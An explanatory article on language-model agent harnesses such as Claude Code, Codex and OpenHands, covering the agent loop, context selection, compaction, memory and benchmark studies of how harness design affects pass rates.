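# Model-agnostic agent harnesses: how context selection, tools and middleware shape what language-model agents do

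## What is an agent harness, and what does it do that the model does not?

An agent harness is the software around a language model that turns the model into an agent, a system that can carry out a task through many actions, such as reading files, running programs and editing code. The model itself receives text (and sometimes images) and returns text. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, and determines when the work is over. Programmers hand over whole coding tasks to harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and Claude, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Codex is OpenAI's harness for its GPT models. Many papers call a harness a "scaffold".

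### What a bare model lacks

In each call, a model takes in text and returns text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly released models, describes a model as having no memory between calls and no loop. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) adds that a model cannot run code, look up recent information or install the software that a task needs. Even a chatbot needs a program to store the earlier messages and send them again with each new one, which makes the model appear to remember the conversation.

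Models read and write tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output (*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin, 2026). Anything meant to influence the next response must fit in this window, including the task, the instructions, the relevant files and the results of earlier actions.

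A model acts through tool calls. The input describes the available tools, and the model can respond with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The model only writes the request. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and each call to the model is a step. In Codex, the loop continues until the model returns a message without a tool call, and Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

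The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history again at every step. OpenAI's interface lets a call refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use this feature, partly to support customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls send about 55,000 tokens in total and a hundred calls send about five million, although caching earlier computation reduces the work of processing them.

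### A formal definition

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of five harnesses on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. The harness starts from the initial state $s_0$ of a task $x$ and goes through the same cycle for as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$. It first prepares the model's input:

$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

The model responds to that input:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

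The harness then acts on the response:

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid x, s_t, a_t)$$

At step $t$, the state $s_t$ includes the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. $C_h$ builds the context $c_t$, the input for this model call, from that state. $\pi_m$ is the model $m$ as a probability distribution over responses, and $\sim$ means a random draw, so the same model can respond differently to the same context. $U_h$ executes the response $a_t$, collects the observation $o_t$ (such as the output of a command) and produces the next state. $T_h$ determines from the state whether to stop. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$. The task's scoring rule $R_x$ assigns the full record of a run, $\tau$, a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

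The model appears in only one of the three expressions, and its input is $c_t$ rather than the state itself. Two harnesses with identical files and recorded histories can therefore give the same model different inputs. Besides executing commands, $U_h$ includes what Wang and colleagues describe as checks on a tool's output and any extra model calls, such as a request to summarise old history. Part of the harness's own work can therefore run on the model.

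An alternative definition, in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), treats a harness as a context-management system that aims to supply everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This fits the fact that a model responds only to its context, but it fits less well with controls such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files, which work whether or not the model's input mentions them.

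Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, includes such controls in the definition. A harness must have a loop, tools that can change something outside the model, management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The choice of what goes into the context must also depend on the content of the task, so cutting old text when the window fills up does not qualify. That rule would exclude mini-SWE-agent, whose core takes about 100 lines of code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes its context management as a history that grows without limit. Researchers nonetheless use mini-SWE-agent as the minimal harness against which to compare bigger ones. Wang and colleagues' definition includes it, with a $C_h$ that returns the full history, which makes theirs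 the better definition for comparisons.

### A failing test, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with the request "fix the failing tests". Suppose the project has a function that counts the days between two dates, and its result is off by one. Before the first call to the model, the harness combines the user's request with its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and some facts about the working folder. A run could then go as follows.

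1. The model requests a run of the test suite. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, runs it and adds the output to the history. One test has failed, and the error message names a file, `dates.py`.
2. The model, with that error message now in its input, requests the contents of `dates.py`. The harness reads the file from the disk and adds the text to the history.
3. The model returns an edit that changes one line. The harness saves a copy of the old file, so that the user can undo the change, and writes the new version.
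4. The model requests the test suite again. The harness runs it and adds the result, which shows every test passing.
5. The model returns a short description of the fix and no tool call. The harness stops the loop and displays the message.

The model found the error and worked out the fix, and a better harness would not have done this if the model had failed to. The harness did the reading, running, writing, storing and stopping. If the model had output a success message right after step 3, the stopping rule that Bolin describes for Codex would have ended the run with the fix unchecked. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, has a guard that can block the end of a run until a check has run, so the same response from the same model can lead to a different result.

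### The parts of a modern harness

Published lists of parts vary in length. Barbaste and colleagues count seven subsystems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, six components, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, twelve modules. They cover much the same ground:

- The instructions, or system prompt, are a standing text on how to work and what to avoid, which accompanies every call.
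- Context selection picks the files, tool descriptions and pieces of history for a given call, and compaction shortens the history before it outgrows the window.
- Memory consists of notes outside the model, usually plain files, that the harness can load again in a later session.
- Tools are the functions open to the model, from a single command line in mini-SWE-agent to 43 separate tools in Claude Code.
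- Planning support provides a task list that the model writes and updates, and that the harness keeps putting back into the input.
- Subagents are separate model runs with their own histories, which take over part of a task and return a report.
- Middleware is removable code at fixed points of the loop, such as a check that runs the tests after every edit.
- Permissions determine which actions go ahead at once, which wait for a person's approval and which the harness refuses.
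- Logs record the messages, tool calls and results, so that people can trace what happened.

Much of the code in a large harness has little to do with supporting the model. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the source code of OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and the libraries that connect to them. The size of a harness is therefore a poor guide to how much it does for the model.

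### Frameworks, user files and evaluation harnesses

A framework is a library for building agents, while a harness is a program that runs one. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied imports LangChain, the best-known framework, or a comparable general-purpose one; the developers wrote their own agent loops.

The boundary has since become less clear from both sides. LangChain, where Trivedy works, now ships its own harness, Deep Agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) split the existing OpenHands harness into four packages that programmers can build on: the core, the tools, the execution environments and a server. Macedo offers a sensible test. A library is a harness if it already runs the loop, with context management and controls, and only raw material for a harness if it leaves the programmer to write the loop.

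Users also add their own files, such as an AGENTS.md file, which lists a project's conventions in plain text, and skills, which are written procedures that the harness loads only when a task needs them. Trivedy counts these files as part of the harness, on the principle that everything except the model is harness, and so does Osmani (2026) in *Agent Harness Engineering*. That makes sense for someone tuning a personal setup. Osmani advises adding a rule each time the agent makes a mistake, and it hardly matters whether the rule is in a text file or in code.

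Counting a user's files as part of the harness makes harnesses harder to compare, because different harnesses can load the same files. Nine of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study can load skills in the same file format, and Claude Code can load an AGENTS.md file written for other agents. If a skill raises the score in two harnesses, the gain comes from the skill. It is cleaner to define the harness as the software its maker ships, and to treat the user's files as material it loads.

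An evaluation harness runs finished agents on a set of test tasks and scores the results. It wraps the whole agent, including the agent harness around the model.

### Origins

Macedo traces the word "harness" from an Old French term for armour to the straps that tie a horse to a cart, then to the code software testers use to run a program under controlled conditions, and from there to machine-learning evaluation. "Harness engineering" became a common phrase only in February 2026. Osmani credits Trivedy with coining it, but Barbaste and colleagues found an earlier passing use by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and credit Trivedy with the definition.

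The loop that a harness runs predates the term "agent harness". In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM, a Google model, to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought only adds text to the context for later steps, without affecting the outside world. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer.

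With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 points on a text-based game and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it scored 27.4%, while reasoning without actions scored 29.4%. One frequent error was that the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and OpenHands still includes a detector for such repetition.

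ReAct changed what the model wrote, while Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, changed the interface it used. They argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need an interface designed for them. In an ordinary Linux shell, the models they tested had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and got no feedback after a faulty edit. SWE-agent showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time, capped search results at 50 and rejected edits with syntax errors. On 300 software repair tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with this interface and 11% with the shell alone. Guo and colleagues regard this as the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters for a fixed model.

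*OpenHands* (2024) then offered an open platform on which others could define their own agents without writing the code that executes the agents' actions. Model developers followed with native harnesses, which are designed for their own models. OpenAI launched the Codex command-line program in April 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Mistral have equivalents. By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues had counted more than two dozen actively maintained coding harnesses besides the eleven they had studied.

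### Model-agnostic harnesses and their makers

A model-agnostic harness works with models from different developers. Earendil's *What is a Harness?* (2026) attributes this to a translation layer, code that lets the rest of the harness stay the same when the model changes. Earendil, which makes a model-agnostic harness called Pi, presents the layer as a way for users to stay independent of the AI companies.

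Model-agnostic harnesses differ from native ones in degree. Hugging Face describes Claude Code and Codex as tightly coupled to their makers' models. Yet users can point Codex at any service that implements the same interface as OpenAI's, and Wang and colleagues ran five openly released models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, in both harnesses. The makers of a model-agnostic harness, however, design it so that users can change the model.

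Model developers, start-ups, universities and volunteers all build harnesses, and researchers have begun to compare them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, while *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers openJiuwen, Pi, DeepSeek Harness, OpenHands and Claude Code.

| Harness | Description |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's native harness for Claude, mainly for coding |
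| Codex | OpenAI's native harness for GPT models; open source, with about 1.1 million lines of code |
| DeepSeek Harness | Open-source harness from the Chinese model developer DeepSeek, made up of plug-ins; a minimal mode keeps only a shell and a file editor, for testing models |
| OpenHands | Open platform for software agents, with subagents, automatic retries and explicit verification steps |
| mini-SWE-agent | Research baseline from Princeton and Stanford, with a single command-line tool |
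| OpenCode | Coding harness from the company Anomaly; in July 2026 the most-starred dedicated coding agent on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Pi | Earendil's deliberately small harness, with seven tools and a short system prompt; users add the rest as extensions |
| Goose | Coding harness that the payments company Block started and later donated to a foundation; it puts a listing of the project's files into the input at the outset |
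| OpenClaw | Community-built personal assistant that works through more than 20 messaging services and delegates coding to other agents |
| Hermes | Nous Research's combination of personal assistant and coding harness, in which the agent writes and improves its own skills |
| Deep Agents | LangChain's harness, with a planning tool, subagents and skills |
| openJiuwen | Harness that *Finding the Right Fit* ran with GPT, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models |

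### Benchmarks and pass rates

Most of the evidence about harnesses comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python software projects. In each task, the agent receives a real issue report from GitHub and has to change the code so that the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, also scored with tests. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* uses a variant of Terminal-Bench in which each task runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment, with a limit of 15 minutes.

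The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks for which every test passes, so a repair that passes nine of ten tests counts as a failure. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, a pass rate of 12.5%.

A pass rate measures one model in one harness, so pass rates can be used to compare harnesses only when the model is held fixed. In spring 2026, the makers of OpenHands reported 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and the makers of mini-SWE-agent reported at least 74%, while the figures for the two native harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, were 72.7% and 69.1%. These figures do not rank the harnesses, because they come from different models in different configurations. Barbaste and colleagues dropped them from their comparison table for that reason.

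## How does a harness decide what the model sees during a task?

A harness rebuilds the model's input before every call. It keeps a full record of the run and uses a set of rules, $C_h$ in the definition by Wang and colleagues, to choose what to send.

### The parts of one input

Take the run that repaired `dates.py`. For its third call, a typical harness would assemble the input in this order:

1. The system prompt.
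2. The tool descriptions, which give a name, a purpose and a list of arguments for each tool.
3. The user's request, with some facts about the working folder and any file of project conventions.
4. The history in time order: the request to run the tests, the output with its error message, the request to read `dates.py`, and the text of that file.
5. Short-lived additions, such as the current task list.

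Retrieved material, such as a file the model asks for, enters the history as a tool result and stays there, so the harness sends it again with every later call. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that adds the current plan to each input but never stores it in the history, so old versions do not pile up.

The system prompt and the tool descriptions form the preamble, which hardly changes during a run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured a preamble of 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The difference is small in a window of a million tokens, but in a window of 20,000, Claude Code's preamble would leave 3,400 tokens for the task. Claude Code also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, which makes each later input longer.

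### Loading files in advance or searching on demand

At the first call, the model has no information about the project except what the harness has put in its context. Goose loads a listing of the project's files in advance, while OpenCode loads nothing and leaves the model to search. Loading in advance can save the model a few search steps, but whatever the harness loads takes up room in every later call, whether or not the model needs it. Searching on demand adds less to the context, provided the model looks in the right places.

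*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two harnesses, Goose and OpenCode, on the same 50 command-line tasks. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% and OpenCode 50%; with MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and OpenCode 46%. With Qwen, Goose reportedly used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, or about 40 times as many.

That ratio is doubtful. Goose's figure works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempted task over 18 steps, or about 750 tokens a step. This is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble, the smallest preamble that Liu and Han measured. Goose reports only a single total, which most likely leaves out much of the history that the harness resends at each step. The study lists differences in token accounting among the probable causes of the gap. The two harnesses also differ in many ways besides advance loading, so the comparison gives little reason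 to prefer either approach.

When a model searches on demand, it usually searches by keyword. Fan and colleagues' harness, for example, has one tool that finds files by name and another that finds lines matching a pattern. Keyword search suits program code because searching for a function's name finds every place that uses it. But the search fails when the model guesses the wrong word, such as "login" when the file uses only "authenticate".

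Search by meaning avoids this problem. A separate model converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness converts the query the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest. However, the harness has to keep an index of the embeddings up to date while the agent edits the files, and the search always returns something, even if the project contains nothing relevant. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied the kind of search in their component experiments, so their results don't show which kind works better for an agent.

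Repeated searching seems to help a good deal, though. Each of Wang and colleagues' MedMemory tasks asks a question about a patient's history of 70 to 100 consultations. The answer appears at least ten consultations before the question. A search over the whole history answered 4 of the 23 questions (17%), while the best agents, which could search, read and search again, answered 86%.

### Accuracy falls as the context grows

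Models tend to use long inputs less well than short ones. This is one reason for a harness not to keep everything in context, even though windows of a million tokens are now available. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured this effect with 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of information the agent had to deal with varied from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each size had 75 test cases. The table gives the percentage that each model completed.

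| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Overflow explains part of the fall for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, because the largest setting does not fit in their context windows. It cannot explain the fall for Gemini 3 Flash, whose runs at the 128K setting came to about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window. Its accuracy at that setting was a third of its accuracy at 8K.

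The errors were often careless. In one case, the agent fetched the first 100 products of a catalogue of more than 200, found no match and stopped. In another, it read a vibration value of 1.61 correctly but later wrote it down as 2.46.

These figures do not isolate the effect of context length, because a larger catalogue means more work as well as more text. They also come from late-2025 models, whose developers have since released stronger ones. But in Wang and colleagues' MedMemory runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, was also less accurate when the evidence lay further back in the patient's history, in all five harnesses they tested.

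### Ways to shorten the history

Compaction usually starts with old tool output, which is bulky and often easy to get again. The simplest method replaces the body of an old result with a short marker. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used a more gradual rule, which takes effect once the input reaches half the context window. It keeps the four newest tool results whole and cuts older ones to their beginning and end, with a length limit that halves each time a result's age doubles. In one run, a result shrank from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's input, while the harness kept the full text in its own record. The rule needs no extra model call.

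A second method moves a large output to a file and leaves the file's path and a short preview in the history. The model can then open the file if it needs the rest. Fan and colleagues compared plain deletion with a version that stored the deleted outputs and gave the model a tool for recalling them. Across 32 matched comparisons, the recall tool changed the success rate by an average of −0.36 points. An agent can reread an old file without the tool, and models rarely called it. They did so about once in every two tasks even in the tightest window, and almost never in the largest.

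Summarising also shortens the model's own messages. An extra call, usually to the same model, produces a summary that replaces the older part of the history. The model can no longer see any detail the summary leaves out.

The most drastic method is to clear the whole history and restart from the preamble, the task and notes on what the agent has done and what remains.

Harnesses can combine these methods. In Fan and colleagues' staged version, the harness removes old tool outputs once the history reaches 60% of the usable window, and summarises only if the history still exceeds 85%. It always keeps the task and the most recent steps word for word. The staged version's success rates were close to those of the simpler methods, and it had the lowest cost in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, because deleting old outputs costs less than summarising and often made a summary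 unnecessary.

Keeping bulky text out of the history altogether can work better still. Zeng and colleagues tested this with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools, processes their outputs and returns only the final result. At the 128K setting, GPT-5.2 completed 29 of the 75 cases without help, 30 when the harness cleared old tool results, 27 with summaries and 37 with programmatic tool calling. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the corresponding numbers were 8, 9, 10 and 18. Differences of one or two cases mean little, but gains of eight and ten are stronger evidence of an effect. Part of the gain may come from thoroughness rather than a shorter context, since a program that loops through every page of a catalogue will not stop after the first hundred products.

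### When compaction has to start

Suppose that a harness can send at most 65,536 tokens per call, that the preamble (including the task) takes 15,000, and that each step adds 2,000. The length of the input at call $n$ is then

$$L_n = 15{,}000 + 2{,}000\,(n-1)$$

Call 26 contains 65,000 tokens and still fits. Call 27 would need 67,000, so a harness without compaction loses the run at that point.

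Waiting until call 27 would be unwise, because the harness only estimates the length of its input and a single long test log can add far more than 2,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues' experimental harness, MH-Lab, sets aside 5% of the limit for errors in the estimate and summarises when the input reaches 80% of the rest:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 \times 65{,}536 \approx 49{,}807$$

Call 18 contains 49,000 tokens and call 19 would contain 51,000, so under this rule compaction must start just before call 19.

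Suppose the harness then keeps the last five steps, which take 10,000 tokens, and replaces all earlier steps with a 3,000-token summary. Call 19 then contains 28,000 tokens. The input reaches the threshold again at call 30, and every 11 calls after that if the summary stays the same length. A run of 100 calls would have eight compactions, and the later summaries would be based partly on earlier ones. With a preamble of 800 tokens, the first compaction would happen at call 26.

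### Two experiments with opposite results

Comparing whole harnesses cannot show what compaction contributes, because the harnesses differ in many other ways. Two experiments instead changed one mechanism at a time, in opposite directions.

MH-Lab is a plain agent loop with three switches, for context management, planning and the way tools appear to the model. Wang and colleagues started with all three on and turned off only one at a time. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 107 medical tasks, with three runs per condition. They set the input limit at 65,536 tokens, well below what Qwen's window allows, so that compaction would happen.

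NanoHarness, by Hu and colleagues, starts with the minimal mini-SWE-agent and adds one component at a time: file tools, compaction, a task list, subagents or skills. Compaction first moves large outputs to files, then drops old messages if the history is too long, and adds a summary only if the input is still over a budget of 350,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues tested each version with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a working program without its source code and must write a whole repository that behaves the same way.

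In MH-Lab, turning compaction off was very harmful on some tasks and made no difference on others. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of task | Score with compaction | Change without it | Runs that overflowed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 0.10 | +0.01 | 0 of 96 |
| Questions about a long patient history | 0.88 | −0.12 | 8 of 69 |
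| Clinical data work | 0.12 | −0.04 | 57 of 84 |
| Browser tasks in hospital and insurance portals | 0.44 | −0.39 | 67 of 72 |

The drop in score closely tracks how often runs overflowed the context window. The calculations took about ten steps and never filled the window, and their score did not change. On the patient histories, the score fell by 0.12, which is almost exactly the share of runs that overflowed. The browser tasks took about 100 steps, and without compaction nearly every run hit the limit before finishing.

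The agents rarely completed the clinical data tasks under any condition, so their score could fall only slightly, even though many runs overflowed. The share of correct items they found, a finer measure, fell by 0.29. GPT-OSS-120B also overflowed often on the browser tasks, in 48 of 65 runs, and its score fell by 0.17.

In NanoHarness, adding compaction lowered the score by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and cut input tokens by 54% and 77%, respectively. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to missing information. An agent writing a whole repository has to keep many detailed requirements in view for a long time, and a shortened history may no longer contain them.

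Compaction also probably had few overflows to prevent, so it could do little good. Without it, the average call contained about 38,000 tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if the last calls of a run were twice that long, they were far below the budget of 350,000 tokens. Compaction could still do harm, because its first stage moves large outputs to files even when the history is short.

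The runs also took 41% fewer steps for Qwen3.7-Max and 62% fewer for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This drop in steps produced most of the token saving, since the average call shrank by only 23% and 40%, respectively. Perhaps the agents lost track of the remaining work and stopped too early, but that is a guess, and it does not hold in every configuration. With all the components enabled, including compaction, NanoHarness took more steps than mini-SWE-agent and scored higher.

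The two results are therefore compatible. Compaction lets a run continue when it would otherwise overflow the context window, but it also removes details the model might need. Almost every run in MH-Lab's browser tasks would have overflowed without compaction, whereas hardly any ProgramBench runs would have, so on ProgramBench its main effect was to remove detail.

### The size of the window

If this explanation is right, the benefit of compaction should shrink as the window grows. Fan and colleagues tested this by running four models at four window sizes, with four kinds of compaction and with none. On SWE-bench Verified, compaction raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Without compaction, 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest.

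With the smallest context window, most runs without compaction ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change. Runs with compaction went through the same phases of work but got further. Using compaction mattered much more than the choice among the four methods.

Fan and colleagues found a small average gain even in the largest window, where Hu and colleagues found a loss. The kind of task may explain the difference. A repair on SWE-bench usually touches a few files, so old search results are seldom worth keeping, while writing a repository from scratch depends on details from throughout the run.

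Lewis tested an even tighter window of 20,480 tokens, running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, once with a history that grew until the window was full and once with the gradual trimming rule. Trimming raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared.

The improvement cannot be credited to the trimming rule alone, because the improved version also included a detector that interrupts repeated or stalled work and some safeguards for shell commands. The result is also less certain than it looks from the raw counts, because many of the tasks come from the same few software projects. When Lewis counted projects instead of tasks, the rise in complete solutions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rise in the average share of target tests repaired, from 28% to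 49%, remained significant.

The number of runs that overflow the context window can also overstate how much compaction would help. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and when Liu and Han ran it with Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 11 runs overflowed. Most of these were on tasks that Claude Code and OpenCode also failed, although both compact their histories. A run often becomes long because the agent is stuck, and freeing context space does not help in that case.

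An agent's performance also depends on how its harness handles a full context window. Wang and colleagues switched off summaries in three harnesses, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a window of about 80,000 tokens. The score on questions about patient histories fell from 0.62 to 0.44 in OpenClaw and from 0.52 to 0.38 in Deep Agents, both of which end the run when the input overflows. The score stayed at 0.83 in Hermes because it has a fallback that trims the run's history and continues.

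### How often compaction happens at full window size

Users rarely run agents in windows as small as these. According to the settings listed in *Finding the Right Fit*, Codex compacts within a window of 272,000 tokens and Claude Code within one of a million. When Wang and colleagues gave the harnesses their models' full windows, of 131,072 or 262,144 tokens, the harnesses summarised in only 2 to 5% of runs. Even if summarising turned every one of those runs from failure to success, it would change the average score by at most 5 points. Compaction therefore explains little of the difference between whole harnesses on benchmarks of this length.

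*Finding the Right Fit* reports an even lower rate of compaction for openJiuwen with the model Kimi K3. The harness compacted its history in 1 of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 and in 1 of 120 on another terminal benchmark. In the Terminal-Bench 4 case, it replaced 1,450 messages with three, cutting the history from about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The new history still contained the location of the file to deliver, the scores measured so far, the alternatives the agent had rejected and the point at which to resume. The agent failed the task by two tests, but Pi failed the same two with the same model, so compaction probably did not cause the failure.

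## How does a harness carry knowledge from one session to the next?

When a session ends, its history drops out of the model's input, and the next session starts with the preamble and a new request. An agent that spent an hour finding out how to run a project's tests will have to find out again, unless the harness stored the answer and puts it back into the input.

### Why memory lives outside the model

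A developer could train new facts into the model's weights, but most users of a commercial model cannot do this, and nobody can look up, correct or delete a single fact in the weights as they could a line in a file. This kind of training also tends to work badly. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory designs in the same harness, using tests that included LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. With Qwen3-32B, extra weights trained on the history scored 0.29 out of 1, while a simple search for similar passages scored 0.55.

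The other alternative is to send the whole history every time, which scored only 0.19 on LongMemEval. But it came second with all three models on LoCoMo, another test of conversational memory. LoCoMo's conversations are short, at 16,000 to 26,000 tokens according to *MemMachine* (2026). *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), which has 75,336 questions, likewise found that the full history can be more than twice as accurate as search-based memory systems for a user's first 150 or so conversations. A separate memory is therefore useful mainly once the history is long. In coding, that happens quickly, because one request can take hundreds of tool calls.

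### What harnesses store and how they find it again

An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, is the simplest kind of memory. A developer writes it, or has the agent write it with a built-in command, and the harness loads the whole file at the start of every session. It typically covers how to run the tests, the code style and the project's layout. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes one from a bioinformatics library that has just 21 lines.

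Agents can also use ordinary tool calls to write notes while they work, then search or open them in a later session. The idea goes back to MemGPT (Packer and colleagues, 2023), which borrows from the way an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGPT as giving the model control over moving information between the context window and outside storage.

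A fact database leaves less work to the agent. After a conversation, the harness calls a model to extract short facts, such as a user's preference for morning flights, and stores them. For each new request, it ranks the facts and loads the top few. Mem0, an open-source system, keeps a flat list of facts. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) tested a set-up in which Mem0 fetched the 20 facts whose embeddings were closest to the query. A database can also rank facts by recency or importance, or link them in a graph, as the system Zep does.

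With skills, the model chooses what to load. The harness shows only each skill's name and a short description until the model requests the full text, which it may never do. Wang and colleagues found that three harnesses offered skill tools in every run checked, but no model used one.

### How a stale note can win

Suppose that a user asks an agent to publish a project's documentation, and that the harness has three stored notes. It scores each note by adding three numbers between 0 and 1:

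$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + \text{recency} + \text{importance}$$

Similarity measures how closely the note matches the request. Recency starts at 1 and halves every 30 days, so it equals $0.5^{\,\text{age}/30}$, with age in days. A model rated the importance when it stored the note. The values here are invented for illustration.

| Note | Age in days | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Score |
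|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To publish the documentation, run `make publish`." | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| "The site has moved to a new host, which rebuilds it after every merge." | 3 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| "The documentation uses British spelling." | 15 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.51 |

The first note ranks highest even though its command still uploads to the old host. Its wording is closest to the request, and it was important when the model rated it. Doubling the weight of recency would put the second note ahead, by 2.91 to 2.70, but would also lower the ranking of every old note that is still true. If the harness loads the top two notes instead, the model has to infer that the second makes the first obsolete, although the second never mentions the command.

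### Tests of instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents complete tasks. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. Of the 438 tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench, whose projects had no instruction files, and 138 were new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that an agent had generated. The agents also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

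Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files had a clearer effect on cost, raising it by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks.

The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more code. Nearly all the files from three of the four models included an overview of the project's layout, but these overviews did not lead agents to the relevant code in fewer steps. Agents can easily find code by searching, so an overview may add little.

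*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, although it could only rule out gains of more than 10 to 15 points. One selective way of supplying the context did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite.

These results are a good reason not to generate an instruction file in the hope of a higher pass rate. They are weaker evidence about files that record a project's conventions. A rule about naming or error handling can serve its purpose without changing whether the tests pass, and a model is most likely to know the usual tools already in Python projects.

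### Plain search against dedicated memory systems

Most dedicated memory systems process the history before anyone asks a question, for example by extracting facts, writing summaries or building a graph. A simpler option is plain retrieval, which splits the raw history into passages and fetches those closest to the question. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven dedicated systems with plain retrieval on three benchmarks and three models, for a total of 99 comparisons. The dedicated system scored lower in 75 of them, and in 90 when plain retrieval had a second round of search. On LongMemEval with GPT-5.6 Luna, two rounds of plain retrieval answered 90% of the questions, while the dedicated systems answered between 63% and 84%.

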